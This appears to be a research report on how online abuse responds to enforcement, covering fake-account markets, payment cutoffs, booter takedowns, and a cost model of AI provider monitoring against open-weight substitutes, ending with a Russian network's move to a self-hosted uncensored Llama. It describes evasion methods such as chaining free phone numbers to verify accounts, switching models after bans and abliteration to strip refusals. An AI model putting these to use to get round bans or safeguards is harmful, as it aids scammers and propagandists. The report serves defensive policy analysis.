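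The price of an account hardly changed, but the cost of a working one depended on how many were dead. When accounts sold for four cents each and 90 percent were dead, a buyer paid 40 cents for each one that worked. Two weeks later, that figure was below nine cents. Buyers may have paid less than this, because some merchants replaced dead accounts for free.

The purge hurt merchants because they kept accounts in stock for a median of 31 days before selling them. It did not stop them from registering new ones, and Thomas and colleagues concluded that Twitter would have to catch fake accounts at sign-up. They did not measure whether Twitter's users saw less spam. In a typical month, the 27 merchants had supplied only 10 to 20 percent of the accounts that Twitter later flagged as spam.

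Twitter received requests to restore only 0.08 percent of the suspended accounts, and its staff judged 93 percent of those requests to be fraudulent. Anthropic receives about 3.5 appeals per 100 bans, more than forty times the rate. The difference is weak evidence about how accurate the suspensions and bans were, because many of the Twitter accounts had not yet been sold and so had no user to notice the suspension.

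### Cheap phone numbers at Google

Google already required a phone number for many new accounts, and these phone-verified accounts cost far more than Twitter accounts. But in 2014 Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues reported in *Dialing Back Phone Verified Account Abuse* that the price of the Google accounts had fallen by 30 to 40 percent at the cheaper merchants. They took this as a sign that one of Google's defences had failed, and tried to find out which one.

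The merchants had found a way to get phone numbers from free services. They solved one CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep software out) to get a number from a free texting service, then used that number to claim five forwarding numbers from Google Voice, Google's internet phone service. Each forwarding number could verify five Google accounts, so one CAPTCHA yielded 25 accounts. Paid CAPTCHA solvers charged 70 cents per thousand, so the phone numbers for 25,000 accounts cost about 70 cents. SIM cards for that many accounts would have cost between 700 and 2,100 dollars, at 140 to 420 dollars per thousand cards and five accounts per card.

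In January Google blocked phone numbers that people could get by solving a CAPTCHA. It also limited other known internet phone numbers, and numbers from some mobile operators in India and Indonesia, to one account each. Prices returned to their old level, a rise of 43 to 67 percent from the low point. In April the researchers bought 2,478 more accounts. The share verified through the most abused carrier, an American internet phone company, had dropped from 80 to 12 percent, but merchants had already found some internet phone services that were new to the researchers.

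Google had thus restored the old price without ending the trade. Limiting most of these numbers instead of banning them also protected honest customers, because a limit of one account hinders a merchant who wants a thousand without affecting a person who wants only one. About 41 percent of the accounts verified through that American carrier were legitimate, as were more than 90 percent at the other large carriers.

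Google still limits the number of accounts per phone number, according to its *Verify your account*, which advises people who reach the limit to borrow a friend's or relative's number. The limit should also work well against the disposable numbers described in *Your Code is 0000* (2023). These numbers are free and shared on public websites where anyone can read the incoming texts, so strangers quickly use up each number's allowance.

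### Laws against SIM farms and third-party registration

Some governments now restrict the supply of phone numbers. Britain has banned SIM farms, and a Russian ban on registering accounts for third parties took effect in 2025. If these laws work, verification codes from the two countries should become scarcer and more expensive. The Cambridge index records those prices daily, but its published averages end in July 2025, which is too early to judge either law.

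A fair test would compare the price of a British code with prices in similar countries before and after the ban, because a general rise in demand would affect them all. The size of any price change would also matter, because higher prices hurt click farms far more than romance scammers. Britain's law may do little for an AI provider unless many other countries pass similar ones, because customers can sign up with numbers from countries where they cost less.

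### Card payments for pills and pirated software

Spammers who advertise counterfeit Viagra or pirated software usually work on commission for an affiliate programme, a business that runs the online shops and takes the customers' money. To accept cards, the programme needs a merchant account at a bank, and few banks want such a customer. Those that do often hold back 10 percent of its revenue for 90 to 180 days to cover refunds and fines. A programme with sales of $1 million a month would have $300,000 to $600,000 held by the bank, and could lose all of it if the bank closed the account.

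From 2011, brand owners such as software companies made more use of this weakness. They bought something from a spam-advertised shop and complained to the card network, which traced the payment to a bank and could fine that bank. In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) followed 40 affiliate programmes for about two years by making 429 successful purchases of their own, and obtained records of many of the complaints. With few exceptions, a merchant account that drew a complaint disappeared within 30 days.

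The researchers then looked at their next purchase from the same programme. Merchant accounts also go out of use for ordinary reasons, which gives a rough comparison.

| Merchant accounts that went out of use | Next payment at the same bank | Next payment at a new bank | No further successful purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| No complaint (185) | 36% | 45% | 18% |
| Complaint, all (48) | 10% | 69% | 21% |
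| Complaint, drugs (32) | 9% | 78% | 13% |
| Complaint, software (16) | 13% | 50% | 38% |

Complaints clearly forced programmes to leave their banks, but did much less to stop them from taking cards. After a complaint, 21 percent had no further successful purchase, compared with 18 percent without one. Drug sellers were slightly more likely to keep taking cards after a complaint than without one. Among software sellers, six of 16 merchant accounts (38 percent) had no further successful purchase after a complaint, compared with eight of 44 (18 percent) without one, but chance could produce a gap of that size in so few accounts.

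The evidence that action against pirated software worked therefore rests more on what the sellers wrote. One programme told its spammers in November 2011 that its bank had stopped working and that it was closing until it found another. A participant on a Russian-language forum announced that all such programmes had closed. McCoy and colleagues attribute this to the persistence of a large software company, which complained about every programme and each new merchant account until even banks that specialised in risky customers had no reason to accept one. The complaints against drug sellers covered less of the trade.

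Drug sellers also lost business because they feared that any order might be a test purchase. Some programmes began to demand photo ID, and one spammer reported that only about 10 percent of his orders now went through. The share of drug payments that sellers disguised as something else, such as groceries or cosmetics, rose from about 10 percent in 2010 to nearly 70 percent. One programme that sold pirated software took payments through the merchant account of a Spanish car-hire firm. Two others stopped selling the products of the company that had complained but kept pirating those of other companies.

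### Withdrawing platform payouts

Content farms also depend on a few companies for their income. YouTube and Meta have taken steps to stop paying for mass-produced content. In principle, this should hurt more than a complaint to a bank, because the platform can act alone and keep money it has not yet paid out. For the owner of the Sri Lankan anti-migrant page, losing a month's payout would probably cost at least fourteen times as much as losing his AI subscriptions.

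But a farm can change who pays it. For example, a Facebook payout rule does not affect the Vietnamese networks' income from ads on their own websites. The platform also has to recognise mass-produced content to apply the rule. Meta was paying the man behind Britain Today when reporters found him, so either the rules allowed his videos or nobody had applied them. Following a sample of farms for several months after a platform stops paying them, and recording how many still publish and who pays them, would test the policy better than a count of the farms cut off.

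### Attacks for hire

Police have tried closing the sellers themselves, including booters, which are websites that knock other people's internet connections or websites offline by flooding them with traffic (a denial-of-service attack). A subscription costs 10 to 20 dollars a month, and using one requires no skill. Many customers are teenagers who want to push an opponent out of an online game.

*Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) estimated the effect of several police actions. The study used decoy servers that booters had unwittingly recruited to count attacks, then modelled the logarithm of each week's expected attacks as the sum of a constant, a steady upward trend, a seasonal term and a term for each event. The term for the FBI's December 2018 operation, which seized 15 web addresses and led to three arrests, was −0.393. Since e to the power of −0.393 is about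 0.675, attacks ran 32 percent below the level predicted from the trend and the season, and this reduction lasted ten weeks.

In October 2016, after a telephone call between its owner and an FBI agent, HackForums closed the section where booters (services that sell denial-of-service attacks) advertised and customers compared them. Attacks stayed 30 percent below the expected level for 13 weeks, the longest effect of the interventions studied. Closing Webstresser, then the biggest booter, in April 2018 had a weaker effect, with attacks falling 21 percent for three weeks. Attacks also fell by 24 and 40 percent in two cases after individual offenders were sentenced, but the second fall coincided with other disruptions, and Collier and colleagues found no consistent effect of court cases.

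The researchers first looked for dips in the attack series and then matched them to events. There were so many arrests and court cases in this period that some matches could be coincidences. The differences between countries make the larger effects more believable. For example, the Webstresser closure reduced attacks in the United States and much of Europe but had no significant effect in Russia, where booter users had less to fear from Western police.

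A larger operation four years later did no better. In December 2022, police seized the web addresses of 48 booters, about half of those in business. In *Assessing the Aftermath*, Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) found that 25 of them returned, usually under almost the same name, after a median of 19 hours. The returning sites drew 80 to 90 percent fewer visits than before, but the number of attacks fell by 20 to 40 percent and recovered within about six weeks. The seizures may have caused only part of that fall, because attacks often dip around Christmas anyway. When police seized 11 booters in May 2023, all of them returned, after a median of 42 hours, and the number of attacks did not clearly change.

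The trends in visits and attacks differed because customers could switch to other booters. The two largest booters survived both operations, and small new ones opened. Tracking only the seized sites would have made the operations look very successful.

### Warnings and fake shops

Police also tried to deter customers. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google search adverts warning people who looked for booters that denial-of-service attacks are illegal. Only people in Britain saw the adverts, so the United States can serve as a comparison. With attacks in both countries indexed to the same starting level, the slope of the British trend fell from 3.2 in 2017 to −0.1 during the campaign, while the American slope rose from 5.3 to 6.8. British attacks began to rise again in August 2018.

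The campaign cost a few thousand pounds, according to Vu and colleagues. It is the best-designed test of the police actions because it has a comparison country, but it tested the adverts in only one country. Vu and colleagues report that similar adverts elsewhere in Europe had mixed and short-lived effects. Collier and colleagues think the British adverts kept new customers from starting but did not persuade existing ones to stop, because many people believed that booters were more or less legal.

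In 2022 the agency also ran fake booter websites, which gave visitors who registered a warning instead of an attack. The sites drew only about 7,000 visits in two months, but Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters*, a summary by Cambridge researchers, argues that they mattered more for giving customers a reason to distrust other booters, since any of them might belong to the police. In their posts, HackForums users did come to treat arrest as more likely than they had five years earlier, but the police had taken so many other steps that nobody can say which one caused the change.

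### Is payment the weakest point?

| Point of attack | What it took | What offenders had to replace | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter accounts | A detector and one bulk suspension | Stock worth four cents an account | Nearly half of new accounts worked after two weeks |
| Google's phone checks | New limits on some carriers | Almost free phone numbers | Accounts still on sale three months later, at the old, higher price |
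| Merchant accounts | Test purchases at tens of dollars each, and persistence | A bank, and the money it held | Most drug sellers found a new bank; pirated software largely lost card payments |
| Booter websites | Police work in several countries | A web address | Three to ten weeks, where there was an effect |
| The booters' forum | Pressure on one owner | A place to find customers | 13 weeks |
| Publicity | A few thousand pounds | New customers | Growth resumed about two months after the adverts stopped |

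Payment is arguably the weakest point for a business that sells to the public. A programme can replace a web address in minutes for a few dollars, but finding a new bank can take weeks, and the old one may keep a large deposit. A complaint costs the defender little more than the price of the goods.

When PayPal closed booters' accounts, the booters switched to Bitcoin, but most of their customers did not follow. At vDOS, a large booter, only 11 percent of PayPal customers switched, according to research that Collier and colleagues cite. Park (2016), in *Active Data Collection Techniques to Understand Online Scammers and Cybercriminals*, likewise concludes that such action limits sellers and makes accepting money riskier for them. Even so, vDOS probably stayed profitable until the police arrested its operators.

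The evidence does not prove that cutting off payments works better than every other intervention. McCoy and colleagues measured whether shops could still take cards, but nobody measured how much less spam people received. The forum closure and the search adverts were also cheap, and both had a measured effect on the harm itself.

The banks in these cases handled the money offenders took in, whereas an AI provider handles money they spend. If a provider refuses a scam office's card, the office still collects from its victims and can pay with another virtual card the same afternoon. Payment checks at a provider are therefore closer to Twitter's email confirmation, which raised the price of a fake account from 3 cents to 4.7 cents.

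Access resellers are the exception, because they sell to the public and have to get paid. A provider could buy from a reseller, see which company processes the payment, and complain, much as the software company did. This would be harder than it was in 2011, because some resellers accept only cryptocurrency, and a payment company in another country may not regard reselling Claude as its problem. The resellers' customers are also often programmers, who are more likely than Viagra buyers to know how to pay in an unusual way.

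### How much abuse moves elsewhere

Criminologists have studied the displacement of burglary and street crime for decades. Their reviews of crime-prevention projects generally find that some offenders move to the next street or change their method, but usually not enough to cancel the gain. Sometimes crime also falls in places the project did not cover, which criminologists call a diffusion of benefits. One reason is that offenders do not know exactly where the extra risk ends.

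If a ban stops 1,000 scam messages a day and scammers send 400 of them using another company's model instead, displacement is 40 percent and people receive 600 fewer a day. They would receive as many as before only if displacement were 100 percent.

The booter studies contain examples of both effects. When police closed Webstresser, several smaller booters vanished too, probably because it had been carrying out attacks for them. But attacks on the Netherlands rose by 146 percent, apparently in revenge for the Dutch police leading the operation. Drug markets on the dark web recovered faster than the reviews of street crime might suggest. Collier and colleagues cite research finding that a large police operation reduced the number of active dealers for about two months, with no lasting effect on trade, and that sales rose after a much-publicised sentence.

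Online displacement is also easy to overlook, because there are no neighbouring streets to check as there are in a study of burglary. After the FBI's operation in December 2018, the number of attacks recorded by the decoy servers stayed flat, but the booters' own counters started rising again in March. The booters seem to have switched to a kind of attack that the decoys did not record. An AI provider that judged a ban by its own traffic could make the same mistake and count all 1,000 messages as prevented.

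### What carries over to AI providers

The earlier offenders had no free substitute for what they lost. Spammers needed Twitter because their targets were there, and pill sellers needed card payments because their customers had cards. But a scam office that loses access to one model can use any other it can get, because its victims never learn which model translated the message.

Booter customers are a closer match for low-skill misusers of AI models. They were unskilled and rented a service that several competitors offered at a similar price, and about a quarter of visitors to the seized sites had tried more than one booter. Attacks probably recovered within weeks because customers could switch so easily. But the competing booters were also illegal, so police could close dozens on the same day. The substitutes for a commercial AI model include models from other lawful companies and open-weight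 models that nobody can recall. For an operator able to use them, the interruption may be much shorter than six weeks.

Other conditions apply better to AI resellers. The booters that came back lost most of their visitors even though they announced their new addresses on Telegram, and some customers' software kept sending orders to seized sites for months. People who buy AI access from a reseller may be just as slow to follow it to a new address. Resellers also hold accounts in bulk, as the Twitter merchants did, so closing all of a reseller's accounts at once destroys stock it has already paid for.

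Repeated enforcement helps if it targets something that is slow to replace. The software company kept complaining, and banks stopped accepting its targets. The police returned to the booters after less than five months and found them better prepared. Nine booters lost their web addresses in both rounds, and in the second they typically had a site running within an hour of registering its new address. Banning accounts that cost a few cents is more like seizing web addresses than cutting off payments. A provider that wants its second round of bans to work better than the first therefore has to raise the price of an account between rounds, as Google did with phone numbers.

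Warnings would suit only some operators. Booter customers were often young and thought they were doing nothing illegal, whereas a worker in a scam compound knows what he is doing and may have no choice. Students who pay for courses on AI content are more like the booter customers, since a coach has told them the work is an ordinary side job. A provider could reach them more cheaply than the police could, by showing a notice inside the product when someone pastes in a well-known farm prompt. It could show the notice to a random half of those accounts and compare how many in each half carried on, which would be a better experiment than any of the studies above.

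## A cost model of monitoring when open-weight models exist

Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, used a mathematical model to estimate what a ban costs an operator who can download a replacement for free. None of the past crackdowns shows this cost. The paper is about propagandists who need many short social media posts, but the arithmetic also applies to comment spam and scam messages. The operator can pay people to write the posts, use a commercial model that its provider monitors, or use an open-weight model that nobody monitors. Musser assumes the operator chooses the cheapest option.

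| Symbol | Meaning | Range Musser used |
|---|---|---|
| w | Hourly wage | $1.41–9.53 |
| L | Posts a person can write in an hour | 5–25 |
| α | How many times faster a person can prompt a model and review its output than write a post | 2–10 |
| IC | Inference cost, the price of generating one output | $0.0006–0.024 |
| p₁, p₂ | Share of outputs good enough to use, from the monitored model and the open-weight model | Varied |
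| λ | Probability that any one output leads to a ban | Varied |
| P | Cost of each ban to the operator | Half an hour's to two hours' wages |
| n | Usable posts the operator needs | Up to 10 million |

The wages and writing speeds come from job advertisements and press reports about Russian troll farms. One reporter who applied for a job learned that staff had to write 200 comments per shift. The review speed is more doubtful, because Musser had to take it from studies of programmers using tools that suggest code. To allow for the uncertainty, he ran a Monte Carlo simulation with 10,000 random combinations of values from these ranges and examined the spread of results.

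### The cost of a post

A post written by a person costs w/L, which averages about 44 cents. If a model writes it and a person reviews it, the labour costs w/(αL), or about 9 cents, and inference adds about 1 cent. The cost of one reviewed output is therefore

c = w/(αL) + IC ≈ $0.10.

If each output costs c and a fraction p of outputs are usable, each usable post costs c/p. When 75 percent are usable, that is about 13 cents, and an operator who needs ten million posts saves roughly 3 million dollars compared with paying writers. On average, a model is worth using once about a quarter of its outputs are usable.

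Monitoring adds the cost of bans. Musser puts this at 6.84 dollars on average, for the time a worker spends opening a new account and getting back to work. To get n usable posts, the operator has to generate n/p₁ outputs, each of which adds an expected Pλ. The whole campaign then costs

n(c + Pλ)/p₁.

If an operator's only alternative to a commercial model is to pay human writers, monitoring can add a lot to the operator's costs, but only if bans are frequent. One ban per thousand outputs adds 0.7 cents to the 10-cent cost of each output. To make an operator give up a model that is 75 percent reliable, the provider would need to ban the operator about once every 25 outputs, although estimates from the random draws range from once in 8 to once in 110. CSET's *How Much Money Could Large Language Models Save Propagandists*, Musser's own summary for a Georgetown University research centre, uses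 a rate of one in ten and says this would be extremely hard to achieve. It would be even harder if the messages were as ordinary as "I had a long day at the hospital".

### When the operator leaves

An open-weight model changes the comparison. Its outputs cost c/p₂ per usable post, with no bans. Musser assumes for simplicity that inference costs the same for both models, so the operator stays with the monitored model only while

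(c + Pλ)/p₁ < c/p₂.

Multiplying both sides by p₁ and subtracting c gives the switching condition:

Pλ < c(p₁ − p₂)/p₂.

The left side is the expected cost of bans per output, and the right side is what the better model saves the operator per output. Once the cost of bans exceeds those savings, the operator leaves, and further monitoring does not raise its costs.

The most that monitoring can cost is therefore the value of Pλ at the switching point, multiplied by the n/p₁ outputs the operator generates:

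(n/p₁) × c(p₁ − p₂)/p₂ = cn(1/p₂ − 1/p₁).

Neither P nor λ appears in the result. A provider can detect more misuse or increase the operator's loss from each ban, but it cannot make the operator lose more than they would by using the worse model.

Suppose that c is 10 cents, 95 percent of the monitored model's outputs are usable, and the operator needs ten million posts.

| Operator's alternative | Usable share | Leaves at about one ban per | Most that monitoring can cost |
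|---|---|---|---|
| Human writers only | – | 22 outputs | $3.3 million |
| Open-weight model 90% as reliable | 85.5% | 600 outputs | $117,000 |
| Open-weight model 99% as reliable | 94.05% | 6,800 outputs | $11,000 |

Even a clearly worse open-weight model removes more than 95 percent of the cost that monitoring could impose on an operator. At the switching point in the second row, the operator would have been banned about 17,000 times, and its costs would have risen by only 11 percent.

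If the provider adds an identity check and the operator pays a stranger 20 dollars to pass it after each ban, each ban costs 26.84 dollars, and the operator leaves at one ban per 2,400 outputs instead of one per 600. The most it can lose is still 117,000 dollars. Losses from refusals count toward the same limit. If the provider trains its model to refuse more requests and the usable share of outputs falls from 95 to 90 percent, the operator loses about 58,000 dollars in wasted outputs, and bans can cost it only another 58,000 before it leaves.

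Providers do not publish λ, but Anthropic's figures on distillation give a rough idea of its size. The campaign it attributed to Alibaba in June used about one account per 1,150 requests. If every account ended in a ban, an operator with Musser's costs would have accepted that rate when the open-weight model was 90 percent as reliable, but not when it was 99 percent as reliable. A company collecting training data may value each answer much more than a spammer does, so it may tolerate more bans.

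One of Musser's published results does not fit his formula. For models with usable shares of 75 and 70 percent, he gives a maximum loss of $740,000 over ten million posts, with an upper bound of $3 million. The formula gives about $95,000 at average costs, and only $930,000 with the highest wage, slowest work and most expensive inference in his ranges. His other estimate, of under $250,000 when the open-weight model is 90 percent as reliable, agrees with the formula.

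### The cost of moving

Setting up an open-weight model also costs money, which Musser adds as a fixed cost, FC. This raises the maximum cost that monitoring can impose on the operator to cn(1/p₂ − 1/p₁) + FC. In his example, the operator spends $600 to fine-tune a model (train it further for a particular job) until it matches a monitored one. If the provider bans one output in a thousand, fine-tuning pays off after about 130,000 outputs. Training a model from scratch for $4.6 million would pay off only after about 410 million.

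For a low-skill operator, 600 dollars is probably too little. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) expects many users to lack the skill or incentive to remove an open-weight model's safeguards, though highly motivated users remain a concern. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) states that running the largest models takes still more expertise and equipment, and concludes that the risk from these models comes mainly from well-resourced actors.

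Fixed costs matter most to small operators. Suppose the ten-person scam office needs 100,000 messages and would have to pay a freelancer 2,000 dollars to install a model. With a 10 percent quality gap, monitoring could cost the office up to 3,170 dollars, which is the freelancer's fee plus 1,170 dollars from the gap. That is 30 percent of what it would otherwise spend on the messages, compared with 11 percent for the operator with ten million posts. Musser's conclusion that small campaigns may accept monitoring therefore applies well to low-skill misuse.

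Renting the model from a hosting company would remove most of the fixed cost, though the host could also ban the office.

### Prices since 2023

Musser used prices from 2023, when OpenAI charged 60 dollars per million output tokens for GPT-4. It now charges 50 cents per million output tokens and 10 cents per million input tokens for GPT-6 Luna. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Rate Card* lists the same prices for large business customers. The price of the best model has fallen much more slowly. GPT-6.2 Astra costs 40 dollars per million output tokens and 8 dollars per million input tokens.

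Open-weight models are not clearly cheaper. DeepSeek charges one yuan per million input tokens and four per million output tokens for its open-weight V4.1 Flash, and twice as much at peak hours (TechNode, *DeepSeek formally launches V4.1 Flash, routes V4 Pro requests to Flash*, 2026). If each scam message needs 500 tokens of instructions and 40 tokens of reply, a million messages cost $70 with Luna, about $94 with V4.1 Flash off-peak (at seven yuan to the dollar), and $5,600 with Astra.

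Competition is part of the reason. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that OpenAI cut the price of an earlier Luna model by about 80 percent in July, while under pressure from cheap Chinese open-weight models. An operator who leaves a monitored model today is therefore more likely to be trying to escape bans than to save money on tokens.

None of this changes Musser's result much as long as a person reviews every post. At Luna's price, inference adds almost nothing to c, which falls from 10 cents to 9. The most that monitoring can cost in the 90 percent case falls from $117,000 to $105,000.

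The wage estimate matters more. *Tailored Truths* (2025), a study of how well models persuade people, cites pay of $660 a month for Russian troll-farm workers who write 100 comments a day. If they work every day, that is 22 cents per comment, half of Musser's average, and using that figure would nearly halve the result.

Market prices suggest an even lower figure for the cheapest work. In 2025, NATO's researchers bought comments for as little as 0.7 euro cents each, including the accounts that posted them. Sellers who charge that little can't be paying 9 cents to have each comment reviewed.

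### Messages that nobody reviews

Musser's assumption of a human reviewer is reasonable for a propaganda office that cares about the consistency of its personas, but it may not be for junk content. *The Economics of Information Pollution in the Age of AI* (2025) builds this difference into a theoretical model by assuming that AI replaces skilled labour in low-quality content but complements it in high-quality content. Cheaper AI then lowers the cost of junk more than the cost of good work. This result follows directly from the assumption, so it is not independent evidence, but it fits the dating-app studio, which left most of its messages to Claude.

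As review takes less labour, c falls, and so does the possible cost of monitoring. Throughout the table, the open-weight model is 90 percent as reliable as the monitored one, and a ban costs 6.84 dollars.

| Way of working | Cost per output (c) | Leaves at about one ban per | Most that monitoring can cost over 10 million posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person reviews each post, 2023 prices | $0.10 | 600 outputs | $117,000 |
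| Person reviews each post, Luna's price | $0.09 | 700 outputs | $105,000 |
| Review is 50 times as fast as writing | $0.009 | 7,000 outputs | $10,000 |
| No review | $0.00007 | 900,000 outputs | $82 |

Two of the cost model's assumptions fail in the last row, so monitoring may not do as badly there as the row suggests. One is that both AI models cost the same to run. A difference of a fraction of a cent per message is negligible next to the wages for human review, but without review it can determine which model the operator uses. At the prices above, ten million usable messages would cost about 740 dollars with Luna and 1,100 with V4.1 Flash, so monitoring could cost the operator up to about 370 dollars before switching to V4.1 Flash became cheaper.

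Self-hosting can widen the cost difference. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (2024) compares ways of producing ten fake news articles a day. A month of articles would cost about $4,500 from human writers, $9 from the open-weight Llama 3 70B on a rented machine, and $0.30 through Google's API. An operator would save $8.70 a month by staying with Google, slightly more than the cost of one ban.

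The other assumption is that a bad output costs only the price of generating another. When nobody reviews the messages, bad ones reach the target, who may stop replying, and Musser's cost model does not include the income the operator then loses. If the better model brought in one extra victim worth $1,000 for every 100,000 messages, the operator would earn an extra cent per message, more than 140 times the price of writing one with Luna. The operator would then keep using the better model until bans came more often than about once per 700 messages, roughly the same point as with human review.

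Automation therefore doesn't necessarily make monitoring worthless, but the quality gap has to be measured in victims or clicks instead of usable posts. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), which used models to write phishing emails tailored to their targets, shows why cost alone is not very informative. Each email cost 0.2 to 0.4 cents to generate, but among the open models, the fast Gemma-7B had the lowest success rate, 60 percent, and LLaMA 3.3 took about 17 seconds per output.

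### Scam workers against software

Insiders at scam compounds told Gressel and colleagues that trafficked labour was still cheaper than using a model through an API, and that cost was the main barrier to full automation. This seems to conflict with the prices above. *Tailored Truths* cites a wage of 722 dollars a month for scam workers in Myanmar, or 2.13 dollars an hour, which implies about 340 hours of work a month.

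A long romance needs more context than a single post. If the model has to read 5,000 tokens of earlier conversation before each reply, an hour's wages would buy about 50 replies from GPT-6.2 Astra or 4,100 from GPT-6 Luna. A worker who types one message a minute sends 60 in that time. The insiders could therefore be right if the model is expensive, but they would be wrong about a cheap model, at least if that model can keep up the romance. Captive workers also cost more than their wages because of housing, guards and bribes.

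They may have been thinking of the cost of building the software. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) estimates that developing a phishing system takes 260 hours of an engineer's time, or $16,120 at American wages. It finds that AI becomes more profitable than expert human phishing at about 5,000 targets. As in Musser's analysis, scale favours AI, but this model counts profit as well as cost. Not all of the development cost would deter an operator from switching AI models, since the operator could probably reuse most of the software.

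Automation has been gradual. The researchers heard of small tests in which one worker used a model to chat with several targets at once, which raises α without removing the reviewer. They had no reports of software running the whole trust-building stage. They expect senior staff to keep handling the final step, which is taking the money. That labour costs the same whichever model wrote the earlier messages, so it does not affect the choice between models.

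### Costs and benefits outside the model

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) criticises Musser's paper for leaving out distribution, such as maintaining fake profiles and avoiding moderation, which probably costs more than writing the posts. It also notes that the paper does not examine whether existing defences work or whether the posts influence anyone. Musser acknowledges that distribution may cost more than content. If distribution cost the same with either model, including it would not change the switching point, but monitoring would become a smaller part of the operator's budget. At five cents per post, distribution would add 500,000 dollars to the ten-million-post campaign, and the 117,000 dollars attributed to monitoring would fall from 11 to under 8 percent of the total.

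Musser also covers only text. Images and voice cost more to generate, so inference prices matter more for them. OpenAI charges five cents a minute for its live voice model, or three dollars an hour, which is more than the Myanmar wage. Voice scams can still be profitable. *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams* (2024) reports an average cost of under 75 cents per successful scam in its tests, which included persuading someone to hand over a gift card. A provider of voice models may have more influence over operators than a provider of text models if open-weight voice models are worse or expensive to run.

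Operators may also fail to choose the cheapest option. Musser notes that deepfakes remained a minor part of Russian propaganda for years after the technology existed, and suggests that ease of use matters more than capability. All 34 insiders Gressel and colleagues interviewed from late 2024 said that workers used ChatGPT daily, and some described strict orders to avoid Chinese models for fear of government surveillance. A Chinese open-weight model run on the compound's own computers would not need to send anything to China, but managers may not know or believe this. An operator who stays with a commercial model for such reasons would put up with more bans than the formula predicts, and could lose more than 117,000 dollars.

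If using a monitored model increases the risk of arrest, the operator should count that risk as part of P. It would then leave the monitored model sooner, and the most it could lose by staying would not change. But an arrest can end an operation altogether, while 6.84-dollar bans cannot, however many there are. The cost model therefore understates the value of monitoring when the provider's records help the police.

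The provider collects those records only while the operator uses the monitored model. Musser's cost model includes the operator's cost of switching to an open-weight model, but not the provider's loss of these records. If the marketing company Comm&Sense had written its comments with a self-hosted model, OpenAI would not have read the sales pitches that led its investigators to five TikTok channels.

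## Observed moves to open-weight models

CopyCop, a Russian network of fake news sites, appears to have switched from a commercial model to a self-hosted one. Its sites pose as local newspapers, political parties and fact-checkers in other countries. They mostly publish rewritten news, which takes little skill to produce, but also invented stories and fake videos, which take more. Researchers attribute the sites to John Mark Dougan, a former Florida sheriff's deputy who fled to Moscow in 2016. Dougan has claimed some of the sites and denied running others.

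### The evidence for OpenAI's models

Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Uses LLMs to Weaponize Influence Content at Scale* (2024) describes a network of twelve sites that had published more than 19,000 articles by March 2024. The sites added new articles every 60 minutes, which suggests that much of the publishing was automated. The network took stories from outlets such as Fox News, Al Jazeera and Russian news sites, and used a model to translate them and change their slant.

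Recorded Future, a security company, learned this because nobody had checked the output. More than 90 articles on one British-themed site still contained an instruction to the model to take a "conservative stance" against the French government's policies. Another leftover passage listed who should look good, including Donald Trump and Russia, and who should look bad, including Democrats and "big pharma". The company judged from these and other markers that the model was very likely OpenAI's. Some of the leftover text, such as the phrase "an AI language model", is weak evidence of who made the model, because several companies' models describe themselves this way.

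### The evidence for a self-hosted model

By September 2025, Recorded Future had instead concluded, in *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025), that the network was probably running an uncensored version of Llama 3, Meta's open-weight model, on its own servers. An uncensored model is one that has been altered so that it seldom refuses requests.

Much of the evidence comes from Dougan himself. At a round table in Moscow in January 2025, he complained that Western models were biased, mentioned an uncensored Llama, and said he had asked the Russian state news agency TASS for articles to train models on. In an interview with French media, he showed a script containing a command to restart Ollama, a program that runs downloaded models on the user's machine. Recorded Future also found a login page for Open WebUI, a chat interface often used with self-hosted models, at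 a web address linked to Dougan.

The identity of the model is much less certain. An article from February 2025 included a note, generated by the model, that gave its knowledge cutoff as January 2023. Recorded Future looked for a version of Llama with a similar cutoff and named the two most popular uncensored ones, each with eight billion parameters. But the cutoffs that models give are often wrong, and Dougan may not have picked a popular version. The company also calls the base model Llama 3.1 in one passage and Llama 3 elsewhere.

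The network grew quickly in 2025. Recorded Future counted at least 300 new sites by September, including 94 aimed at Germany's election. The firm's list of about 140 French sites includes more than 30 mirrors, which show an existing site at a second address, so the number of separate new sites may be closer to 260. Of 35 new American sites, only six had carried the network's invented stories or attracted any mention on social media. The other 29 republished rewritten news, presumably to look real until the network needed them.

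### What the move cost

CopyCop's software prompted the model to return each article as JSON, a structured format that labels the headline and the text so a program can separate them. At least once, the model's output was a message that the source was unclear and a question about what to include, and the software published this as news. An "exclusive" about a coming Russian attack on Ukraine ended with a statement from the model that its tone was objective and factual.

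Recorded Future suspects that the uncensoring is partly to blame. One common method, abliteration, edits a model's parameters to remove the pattern that leads it to refuse. This can make the model worse at following instructions. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), a study of altered open-weight models, cites research in which removing safeguards did not substantially reduce performance on general tasks. The two findings are compatible, since a small model may format its output poorly even before anyone alters it.

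It is also unclear whether the errors became more common. The network had published stray instructions in 2024 too, when it was probably using OpenAI's models. The 90 or so articles with the French instruction were about half a percent of the 19,000, but there is no comparable figure for 2025. The stray instructions are better evidence that nobody reads the articles before publication than that the new model is worse.

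A stray AI reply does CopyCop little harm, because few people read its filler. But a romance scammer could lose a victim by sending one message that begins "It seems that you would like me to rewrite the provided text".

### Did bans cause the switch?

The best evidence on Dougan's motives comes from more than 150 documents that a European intelligence service obtained and showed to the Washington Post. According to the newspaper's October 2024 article, reprinted in the Sun Journal, several of his sites began having trouble reaching Western AI systems that spring. Around then, one of his web addresses was blocked and he had to find a new one for another site. He pressed for money to build a server that would generate its own text. An officer of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, made some of his payments to Dougan after these difficulties began, and the server started running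 that summer.

A ban could explain this sequence, but the article does not name the AI systems or say that a provider had banned him. OpenAI does not allow access from Russia, so a blocked VPN or a refused payment card could have caused the same difficulty.

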